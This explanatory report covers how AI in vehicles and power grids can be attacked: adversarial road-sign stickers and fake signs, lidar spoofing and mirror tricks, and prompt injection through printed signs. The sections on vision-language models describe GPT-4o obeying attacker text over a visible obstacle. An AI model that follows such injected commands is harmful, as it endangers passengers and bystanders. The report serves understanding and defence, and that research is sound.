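# Security risks of deploying immature AI in vehicles and power grids

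## What counts as immature AI in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or basic services, such as power grids, water supplies, hospitals and freight transport. Their operators have used statistical software for decades. They now also use learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. These models may, for example, detect pedestrians in camera images or forecast the next day's demand for electricity. A wrong output can cause a crash or a power cut, and someone who can produce wrong outputs on purpose could cause one deliberately. Governments may then have to decide whether to treat the event as an accident or a foreign attack before anyone knows which it was.

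### Infrastructure and operational technology

The US Congress wrote the most commonly cited American definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes officials' difficulty in applying this definition. The national database of assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the additions included petting zoos and water parks. A separate priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. Dissatisfaction with lists led policymakers to focus on functions, such as supplying electricity, rather than individual assets, such as substations. European Union law also focuses on services.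 The European Parliament's *Resilience of critical entities* (2022), which summarises the relevant directive, describes critical entities as providers of services crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, and the environment.

Defining critical infrastructure by function rather than by asset changes which vehicles count. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates protection across 16 sectors. CISA's *Transportation Systems Sector* page lists trucks, motorcoaches, school buses and traffic management systems, but does not name private cars. One family car is not a vital asset, but a few thousand cars that stop at once on a city's main roads would block freight and ambulances. Freight trucks are therefore the clearer example of critical infrastructure, but private cars also count when many fail together.

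Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, lists transportation systems, industrial control systems and building automation as examples. An error in operational technology can open a valve, trip a circuit breaker or turn a steering wheel, whereas an error in an office network may lose data or money.

### Immaturity

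An AI component is immature if it is given a role in a physical system before testing has established how it behaves under unfamiliar or hostile input. For example, the developers of an automated freight truck might train a model to find other vehicles in camera images and test it over many kilometres of ordinary motorway, but never against a pattern painted on a trailer to confuse it. Similarly, a grid control centre might schedule its power stations using a machine-learning model that forecasts demand. Its engineers might compare the forecasts with several years of past demand and find that the errors are small, but never check what happens when the weather feed contains false temperatures. Both models may be very accurate, but they are immature because the tests left out the conditions an adversary would create.

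A model can be old or very capable and still be immature. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reports on a workshop of US officials, researchers and companies from five infrastructure sectors. It describes anomaly detection and predictive analytics as relatively mature uses because they rest on older, established methods. It warns that newer products, especially generative ones, may fail unexpectedly because nobody can thoroughly test the whole range of inputs. Age is a reasonable first guess at maturity, but a twenty-year-old anomaly detector may never have encountered an input designed to evade it. Exhaustive testing can't be the standard either, because almost every learned model would fail it.

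A more workable standard comes from a phrase in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short NIST note announcing guidance still in preparation. The note's examples of trustworthy systems include monitoring tools that engineers have hardened against adversarial input and that watch for changes outside "verified regions of validity", meaning the range of conditions in which tests have shown that a model works. By this measure, a component is mature when its owners know where that region ends, have tested the component against hostile inputs within it, and can tell when conditions have moved outside it.

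A mature model can also become immature later. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which agencies from seven countries wrote jointly, lists model drift among the known risks. A model drifts when it loses accuracy because the plant around it changes and new data stop resembling the training data. Testing is also unusually hard in infrastructure, since operators can't black out a region to see how a model performs. Crichton and colleagues heard that thorough trials can be prohibitively expensive or technically impossible where a model controls physical equipment.

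### From sensor to steering

An automated vehicle drives by repeating a cycle many times a second. In the perception stage, cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed models that produce a list of nearby objects, each with a type, position and speed. The planning stage predicts where those objects will go and selects a path and speed for the vehicle. The control stage turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The sensors then measure the result for the next cycle. Some developers merge several of these stages into one large network, which removes the list of objects but still depends on the sensors.

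An error early in the chain carries through to the later stages, because the planner receives only the list of objects. Suppose the truck is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, which is 625/10, or 62.5 metres. If the perception model detects a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead, the truck stops in time. If the model misses the lorry for two seconds, the truck covers 50 metres before it starts to brake and hits the lorry at about 11 metres per second (40 km/h), even though planning and control both worked correctly. Detecting an obstacle that isn't there is also dangerous, because the truck brakes hard in front of the traffic behind it.

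How much a person can do about such an error depends on the level of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes the levels by what the human must do.

| Level | Name | Who drives |
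| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | The human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The human, with help on both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, but the human must take over when prompted, to keep the trip safe |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, though it cannot reach every destination without a human |
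| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, to any destination |

The levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so one truck may run at Level 4 on the motorway and Level 0 in the depot. They also describe intended roles, not actual performance. By SAE's definition, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, so the safeguard against a perception error at Levels 1 and 2 is a person who may not be watching. At Level 3, the safeguard is partly a prompt for the driver to take over, which a perception error does not trigger if the system fails to detect it.

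A driving feature's automation level does not show how mature it is. SAE leaves automatic emergency braking out of its levels because it intervenes only for a moment, yet a learned model may trigger it and it can stop a vehicle in traffic. The operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a feature is meant to work, such as motorways in good weather, is more informative than the level. *Driving Automation Definitions* calls the level and the domain together a promise that the developer makes to the public. Immaturity is the gap between that promise and what tests have verified. An adversary can exploit this gap even within the domain, for example on a dry motorway on a clear day.

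### The layers of a control network

A grid has many control loops, and engineers usually group its computers into layers. The common scheme, the Purdue Model, runs from equipment that touches the physical process up to ordinary office systems. CISA and its partner agencies matched each layer with the AI that operators use or might use there.

| Level | What sits there | Typical AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
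| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mostly a source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Lightweight pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that flag early signs of equipment trouble |
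| 3: site-wide supervision | Monitoring across a site or region, and archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT systems | Language models and AI agents for office work; joint analysis of plant and office data |

Readings travel up the stack and decisions travel down, so a model can have physical effects even from a layer with no direct connection to a circuit breaker. For example, suppose a region will need 10,000 megawatts this evening, and the control centre schedules the model's demand forecast plus 500 megawatts in reserve. If the forecast is 8% too low, at 9,200 megawatts, the centre schedules 9,700 and the grid is 300 megawatts short. Operators must then find more power quickly or disconnect customers.

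So far, generative AI is used mostly near the top of the stack. Among the uses reported by 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of it in operational technology, and only limited adoption of older kinds of AI. At the end of 2025, CISA still placed language models typically at Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the control network. These models have a weakness of their own, prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input has the effect of an instruction from its operator. The layers are also less separate than they appear in the table. Equipment makers increasingly build AI into devices, including models that predict the behaviour of grid frequency, and CISA warned that some of these products may need an internet connection to work.

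### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong output. The textbook case involves a very small alteration. Let f be a model that sorts images into classes, x an image it classifies correctly, and δ a change that someone adds. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit low enough that the right answer stays the same. The image still shows a lorry, but the model's output is now something else. A demand forecast produces a number and not a class, so the condition becomes |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≥ τ, where τ is an error big enough to matter, such as the 500 megawatts of reserve.

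A simplified model shows how a tiny change to an image can have a large effect. Suppose a score is the sum of 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Someone who knows the weights can shift every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 10. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes enough like a simple sum for the effect to appear.

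Outside the laboratory, an attacker can rarely change every pixel of an image. A sticker on a road sign greatly changes a small part of the image, and a false temperature reading changes one of a model's many inputs. Both still count as adversarial examples because someone deliberately altered the input and the model's output is wrong.

### Safety, security and two roles for AI

Safety concerns harm that arises without an adversary, as with random noise, while security concerns harm that an adversary causes, as with a chosen change. Official definitions differ slightly. *Mitigating AI Risk*, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guidelines for infrastructure operators, uses NIST's definition of a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. CISA uses "security" only for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and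 availability of information and information systems. Under these definitions, a security breach can make a plant unsafe, so the two properties overlap.

Random failures and deliberate attacks call for different reasoning. If a perception model misreads one image in ten million at random, engineers can estimate how often that will happen on the road and add a second sensor to cover it. But an adversary who has found such an image can show it to every passing truck, so the average error rate gives little guidance. In practice, even specialists find incidents hard to classify. Crichton and colleagues reported from their workshop that it is unclear what qualifies as a cyber incident, an AI incident, a safety incident or some combination of these.

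SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that the DHS guidelines divide the threat into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. An intruder who uses a language model to write malicious code against a utility is using AI to attack, even if the utility has no AI itself. A painted trailer that blinds the truck's perception model is an attack targeting AI. A forecast that goes wrong in an unprecedented heatwave is a design failure. The trailer and forecast examples involve immature AI. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may well use one AI system to search for inputs that mislead another.

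### The argument in four premises

The case that immature AI in infrastructure endangers peace, as well as property and lives, runs as follows.

1. Immature AI adds exploitable weaknesses to vehicles and power grids.
2. The resulting failures are hard to explain and hard to trace.
3. Governments may have to respond before anyone has resolved the doubt.
4. That doubt makes escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, more likely.

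Intruders can already steal passwords and exploit unpatched software, so the word "adds" in the first premise requires AI components to give them something more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) offers one reason to think they do. Human operators are currently a non-digital barrier between an attacker and the physical equipment, and they help the system recover after an attack. Replacing them with AI components may both increase vulnerability and reduce resilience.

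The second premise is that investigators may be unable to tell whether a failure was an attack and, if it was, who carried it out. Attribution means settling both questions, including which state, if any, is responsible. The premise concerns AI in particular because, according to CISA's guidance, an opaque model makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit. The third premise concerns how long investigators need compared with how long political leaders can or will wait.

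Whether doubt pushes leaders towards conflict depends more on people and institutions than on machines. A government that does not know whom to blame might retaliate against the wrong country, or it might hold back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that difficulty in attributing AI-driven cyberattacks could increase the risk of war, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) added that attackers who expect to stay hidden have more reason to strike a power grid. Both discuss AI as the attacker's tool. The four premises apply the same reasoning to AI as the weak component, where a grid operator's own faulty model might set off a crisis with no attacker involved.

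## How an automated vehicle's sensors and models can be deceived

An attacker could make an automated vehicle brake, or fail to brake, by breaking into its computers over a network or just by changing what its sensors pick up from the road. Researchers have done the latter by altering or faking road signs, adding or removing returns in a laser sensor's data, and writing instructions that a vision-language model follows. These attacks often work well in the laboratory, but results on complete vehicles are much more mixed, partly because a wrong output from one model may not affect the braking.

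### From a wrong output to a dangerous manoeuvre

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. Many such papers count an attack as successful when a single model gives a wrong output. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the error would get through the rest of the software and change what the vehicle does.

The danger of a sensor error depends largely on how precisely the attacker can control it, how long it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears. Duration matters because a tracker links detections across camera frames or laser scans. If the car ahead vanishes from one frame, the tracker keeps it in its estimate of the scene, so an attacker has to hide the car for many frames in a row to cause a collision. Distance matters because a planner brakes hard only for objects that are close or predicted to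 be close soon.

Details of the software can also stop an attack that works on a simpler system. In one experiment, researchers arranged objects around a parked car to corrupt the forecast of its movement, which led to needless hard braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, would not forecast a parked car's movement.

Later stages can also make a small error worse. Zhang and colleagues inserted errors into recorded driving data and ran it through a typical chain of detection, tracking and prediction models. When they switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker dropped the car and its history, and the prediction model stopped forecasting its path. When they shifted the automated vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, the prediction model wrongly forecast that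 another vehicle would accelerate towards it. Because the team inserted these errors directly, the experiments don't show that someone at the roadside could produce them.

### Altered and fake road signs

Many cars use a camera and a neural network to detect road signs. In a hiding attack, someone puts a printed pattern on a real sign so that the network no longer detects the sign. In an appearing attack, someone displays a pattern that the network mistakes for a sign. Attackers need a model to design these patterns, which are called adversarial examples. Carmakers don't publish their models, so attackers usually design the pattern using a public model, called a surrogate, and hope it also deceives the car's model.

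A hidden sign is dangerous only in some situations. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack depends on the scene and on the vehicle having no map that records the sign. Missing a stop sign at an empty crossing does no harm, and if the system only shows signs on the dashboard, the driver can still see the real one. A fake sign has a more direct effect on a vehicle that reacts to signs automatically, because the vehicle can brake for a false stop sign on a fast road.

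*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large-scale test of hiding attacks on commercial cars. The team tested four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests (RP2, SIB and FTE). They designed each attack on two surrogates, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and pairing.

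The original researchers had not released their code, so the Irvine team rebuilt the attacks with advice from them. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on public models. The team then drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and repeated every combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. The cars displayed unaltered signs every time.

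Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car but failed to hide a speed limit sign from it.

The results in the original papers were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, at 89.8%, and had been demonstrated on a commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, at 18.9%, but worked reliably in one combination.

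This is good evidence that one sticker will not fool cars in general. But an attacker with the right pattern could still make the vulnerable model miss a stop sign every time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all of each brand's sales, although the team tested only one model per brand.

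### Why fake signs are easier than hidden ones

Part of the gap between laboratory and road comes from a design feature that Wang and colleagues at Irvine discovered and call spatial memorisation. A car with this feature stores a sign's type and position until it has passed the spot, whereas ordinary tracking typically holds a detection for less than three seconds. The team showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

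Sign memory makes hiding harder, because the car has to detect the sign only once on the whole approach. It makes faking easier for the same reason. Let pᵢ be the probability that an attack works at moment i of the approach, and suppose that the m moments are independent. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

The number of moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. For example, a car that detects signs from 50 metres away, travels at 25 metres per second and needs 0.1 seconds has 50/2.5 = 20 moments. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it at all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected at each moment is detected at least once with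 probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At half the speed there are 40 moments, and these probabilities become about 1.5% and 98.5%.

The assumption of independence exaggerates this contrast. Successive camera frames look alike, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If an attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, the probabilities would be 90% and 10%. Real cars fall between these two cases. But faking a sign is never harder than hiding one at equal values of pᵢ, because an attack that succeeds at every moment also succeeds at least once.

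To see how much memory matters, Wang and colleagues measured how often each attack fooled a public model in individual camera frames at different distances. They then used the formula for hidden signs to calculate how often the attack would succeed against a car with memory at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The last two columns of the table give these figures for the easiest case, where the attacker has full access to the model.

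| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on real cars | Average success per frame | Calculated success against sign memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When the team transferred the attacks to six other public models, the average success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% with memory, close to the result on real cars. The appearing version of SIB had a calculated success rate of 64.2% in the same transfer test, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version.

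Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The carmakers' models may differ too much from public ones for most patterns to work on both. The low test speed also gave the cars with memory many more chances to detect each sign than on an ordinary road, so hiding attacks might work somewhat better there.

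The Irvine road tests covered only hidden signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), including two of the Irvine researchers, tested fake signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make patterns that people would take for logos or graffiti but neural networks detect as stop or speed limit signs. An attacker could put such a pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a truck without touching a real sign. The average success rate was 83.3% in physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels, and 97% on the sign-recognition systems of two production car brands. In a driving simulator, the patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while older attacks never did.

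The formulas predict a contrast like the one between 6.67% and 97%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The newer attack uses a different method and was tested on fewer brands. The 97% also refers to what the cars recognised, and the emergency stops took place only in simulation. Still, the two studies suggest that, at least for cars with sign memory, tampering with signs is more likely to cause needless braking than a missed stop sign.

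### False and missing laser returns

A lidar sensor sends out a laser pulse and measures the time Δt until the reflection returns. The distance to the reflecting surface is cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light, because the pulse travels out and back. For example, a reflection after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the vehicle, and sends it to the perception model.

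Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. A laser spoofer sends its own pulses at the lidar, timed to look like reflections. The timing must be precise, since an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. The false points can form an object that doesn't exist or replace the reflections from a real one. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports a small test in which a spoofer tried to remove a traffic cone 2 to 4 metres from the sensor. It removed more than 80% of the cone's points at each distance, and all of them once the team widened the spoofed area. This confirms the principle, but doesn't show that the attack would work on a lorry on a motorway.

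Zhang and colleagues examined how a false vehicle could make a car brake hard. Placing it directly in front of the car would be simplest, but faking a vehicle closer than about 5 metres is difficult against modern sensors and detectors because nearby objects return dense, detailed clusters of lidar points. A more practical way is to create a false vehicle farther off and move it over many frames. The tracker then assigns it a path, the prediction model extends that path in front of the car, and the planner brakes for the predicted collision. The attacker has to sustain the false points, and the attack fails if the camera data outweigh the lidar data.

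Newer sensors are also harder to spoof. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) describes two protections. One is to randomise the timing of the pulses, so that an attacker can't predict when a false reflection should arrive. The other is to give the pulses a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, so that the sensor can reject reflections without it. These protections don't rule out spoofing, and Zhang and colleagues cite attacks on the newer sensors as well.

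An attacker can also deceive lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) directed such interference at five commercial lidar sensors. The wiring inside a sensor acts as an unintended antenna, so the interference can reach both the circuit that receives reflections and the parts that monitor the sensor's condition. The team shifted distance readings by up to 10 centimetres, inserted more than 16,000 false points into the data of one sensor, and hid an object from 5 metres away. They also shut down two of the sensors by triggering their built-in fault protection, and both then needed a manual restart. A shutdown is easier to notice than a missing object, but a vehicle that responds by stopping in its lane still blocks the road.

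Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used only ordinary flat mirrors to deceive lidar. A mirror can deflect a laser pulse to one side, so nothing comes back from the object behind the mirror. It can also deflect the pulse onto another surface and back along the same path. The lidar calculates distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so the second surface appears to be behind the mirror. With a mirror 10 metres away and a wall 6 metres from the mirror, the lidar records an object at 16 metres. Fingerprinting the pulses doesn't help by itself, because the reflections come from the vehicle's own laser.

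In trials with a stationary vehicle, a mirror made a traffic cone 4 metres away disappear completely from the point cloud. When a person drove the vehicle towards a different set of mirrors at 8 km/h, false points appeared in every trial, and larger mirrors produced denser clusters that looked more like a solid object. Yahia and colleagues also report false emergency braking on a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. This is stronger evidence of danger than a corrupted point cloud, because the error made the vehicle brake. But it comes from a research vehicle, and commercial software may process the same points differently.

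### Written text that a model obeys

Some developers now use vision-language models to help vehicles and robots cope with unusual situations. These models take images and text as input and produce text, which might describe a street scene and recommend stopping. They can read text within an image, so an attacker can attempt prompt injection by placing a sign in the camera's view.

The sensors work correctly throughout such an attack. A camera and a lidar may both accurately detect someone holding up a board. The mistake comes afterwards, when the model gives more weight to the words on the board than to the pedestrians in front of the vehicle. Comparing the sensors' readings therefore doesn't reveal the mistake.

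Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a method for finding signs that work. The name stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, which is AI that controls a physical machine. A language model proposes short phrases, and the researchers add each phrase to a set of images and see how the target model responds. A search procedure then looks for the combination of phrase and colours that produces the attacker's chosen command in as many images as possible. In symbols, it looks for the sign s that maximises

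Σᵢ 1[f(q, Iᵢ + s) = yᵢ],

where f is the target model, q is its written instructions, Iᵢ + s is image i with the sign added, and yᵢ is the command that the attacker wants. The bracket counts as 1 when the model gives that command and 0 otherwise. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model, but does need to know its instructions and to be able to query it.

The team's driving test used DriveLM, a research agent that answers questions about images from six cameras and then chooses an action. They took the images from a public collection of street scenes and added the signs digitally. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the signs produced the attacker's command in 81.8% of cases, and in 81.9% of cases on images that the search had not used.

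The team then ran tests with a small robotic vehicle in a hallway. Another robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed the signs, attached them to the other robot or placed them to one side, and photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera in different positions and lighting. For each photograph, they recorded whether the model told the vehicle to proceed. They compared GPT-4o with InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

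| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the other robot | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o gave the attacker's command for at least 87% of the photographs. In one case it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. InternVL often gave the wrong command without any attack, so the raw figures overstate how much of its error the signs caused. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it is better at reading.

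The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In a simulated drone-landing task, GPT-4o followed a sign with optimised colours but poorly chosen words 6.3% of the time. Better words in plain colours raised this to 25.5%, and optimising both raised it to 72.8%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on the driving agent, so bystanders might not understand them. An attacker who used a screen instead of a printed sign could also erase the message afterwards.

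These experiments show that a general-purpose model can prioritize a written command over a visible danger, but not how often a deployed robotaxi would do so. Burbano and colleagues scored the driving agent and the small vehicle on individual images, whereas a moving vehicle makes a series of decisions, each of which changes what it sees next. They did test complete drone flights in a simulator, where a sign diverted the drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs, but landing a drone is a different task from driving in traffic. The driving agent also relied on cameras and one off-the-shelf model. In a vehicle with a separate system that brakes for any obstacle in the lidar data, the language model's command to proceed would not be enough to cause a collision.

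None of this shows that robotaxis are safe from written commands either. Zhang and colleagues left out vehicles that run on a language model or a single large network, so their findings about trackers and other filters may not apply to them. A developer who lets a language model make the final decision at a confusing roadworks site could introduce the weakness that Burbano and colleagues found.

### Defences inside the perception system

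Developers of highly automated vehicles mostly combine cameras and lidar, an approach called sensor fusion, so that at least one sensor will usually be right. Guesmi and Shafique name Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu as examples. If a spoofer removes an obstacle from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had tested only 4 of them against sensor fusion. Most published success rates therefore come from systems with less protection than a typical robotaxi.

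How much sensor fusion helps depends on how the software handles conflicting readings. Suppose that an attack fools the camera 50% of the time and the lidar 20% of the time, independently. If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide one, and succeeds 10% of the time. But an attacker can make the vehicle brake for a false obstacle by fooling either sensor, and succeeds 60% of the time. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding one succeeds 60% of the time and faking one succeeds 10% of the time. Real systems combine the readings in more sophisticated ways, often with a neural network, but they still face this trade-off to some degree. Sign memory involves a similar trade-off, since it protects against hidden signs but makes fake ones more effective.

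Attackers can also target the fusion of camera and lidar data. Zhang and colleagues describe objects that fool both sensors at once. They also describe lidar attacks in carefully chosen areas where the false data dominate the combined result. Timing is another weak point they found. When they delayed the lidar data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead because it was combining data from two different moments.

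Other defences check whether the scene is physically plausible. A solid object should block laser pulses that would otherwise reach objects behind it, and a real vehicle should move smoothly from one frame to the next. Many attacks are too imprecise or intermittent to satisfy these rules. Software can also monitor the planned manoeuvre and intervene if it looks unsafe, though this works better against large or lasting errors than subtle ones. Developers can make the models more robust by including adversarial examples in the training data. But according to Zhang and colleagues, many of these techniques come without guarantees, and attackers who adapt to them remain a serious problem.

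Written commands need a different approach, because a vehicle that ignores all text is also dangerous. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe three identically worded signs that tell a vehicle to turn right. One directs it around a roadblock, one is for a car park unrelated to its route, and one is a trap that would send it over a cliff. The vehicle has to use the surroundings to work out which sign to follow.

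Chang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models, mainly on image editing and household tasks. Most of the models could read text in an image but often ignored it when planning what to do. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. These rates are far below those in the CHAI experiments, probably because the text was plain and competed with an explicit instruction from the user. Chang and colleagues also tried adding faint noise to the images instead of words. With full access to one model, they made it follow the attacker's plan in about 94% of cases, but the same noise worked on a second model at most 14% of the time and almost never on GPT-4o. As with the stickers on road signs, success against a known model did not reliably predict success against an unfamiliar one.

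The proposed defence uses three separate models. One reads any instructions in the scene, another judges whether to follow them, and a third plans the action based on that judgement. With this arrangement, GPT-4o followed 0.7% of misleading instructions, down from 8.0%, and 99.0% of helpful ones, up from 65.0%. GPT-5 still followed no misleading instructions, and its rate for helpful ones rose to 97.0%. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek improved much less and followed only 38.0% of the helpful instructions.

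Chang and colleagues report that the defence also worked on a physical system. Driving would be a harder test because the defence's two extra models add delay, and a vehicle at 25 metres per second covers 12.5 metres in half a second. An attacker could also use a search like CHAI's to look for signs that the judging model accepts.

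## Remote access and failures that spread across a vehicle fleet

An attack with a printed sign or a laser can affect only the vehicles that pass it, but someone who breaks into the computers that manage a fleet could affect hundreds or thousands of vehicles at once, wherever they are. An ordinary mistake in those computers can do the same, and the large robotaxi stoppages of 2025 and 2026 appear to have been accidents.

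### Why a fleet can fail all at once

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but the vehicles in a robotaxi fleet run the same models, download the same updates and maps, and depend on the same servers, mobile networks and remote staff. A fault in any of these can cause a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a design, model or service.

Suppose a city has 1,000 cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in a traffic lane in any given hour. On average, 0.1 cars stop per hour. If the failures are independent, five cars will stop in the same hour only about once in 1,500 years. Now suppose the only cause is a shared fault that stops every car and has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each hour. The average is still 0.1 cars per hour, but all 1,000 cars stop together about once every 14 months.

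Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Reliability engineers often describe the mixture with β, the fraction of each unit's failures that come from a common cause. If each car fails with probability p per hour, the whole fleet fails with probability βp. In the example, a β of 1% means a citywide stoppage about once in 114 years, and a β of 10% means one every 11 years. Most road testing measures the failure rate per car, which gives no information about β. The formula also covers only chance failures, not an intruder in the shared system who could choose when to stop the fleet.

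Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks well-supported automated vehicles could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers, but considers hacking the biggest risk, since malicious software could force vehicles off the road until someone fixes the problem (interview in 林, 2026, *無人計程車最大風險是駭客*). By early September 2026, Texas had 988 registered Waymo vehicles and 420 automated Teslas.

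Shared models also make attacks on sensors more serious. A pattern that keeps one car from detecting a stop sign will probably work on every other car with the same software. An update could remove that weakness from all of them overnight or introduce a new one.

### Who can reach a vehicle remotely

Several organisations have legitimate access to a connected vehicle.

| Route | What it carries | Who controls it |
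| --- | --- | --- |
| Software updates | New programs and models | The manufacturer, sometimes through another company's update platform |
| Connected services | Commands to lock, locate or start the car, and diagnostic data | The manufacturer, which gives accounts to owners, dealers and staff |
| Remote assistance | A robotaxi's questions and a person's advice | The robotaxi company |
| Fleet instructions | Maps, areas to avoid, orders to park or return to a depot | The robotaxi company |
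| Mobile connection | All of the above | A telecoms company |

The harm an intruder could do through any of these routes depends on the vehicle's internal network. A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages. If the internet-connected computer can send messages to the ones that operate the brakes, an intruder may be able to as well.

In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system over the mobile network. They cut the transmission while a reporter from *Wired*, who had agreed to the test, was driving on a motorway. They also disabled the brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software, and the mobile carrier blocked the route on its network. The Jeep didn't drive itself and the attack didn't involve AI, but every vehicle with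 the same entertainment system had the same flaw.

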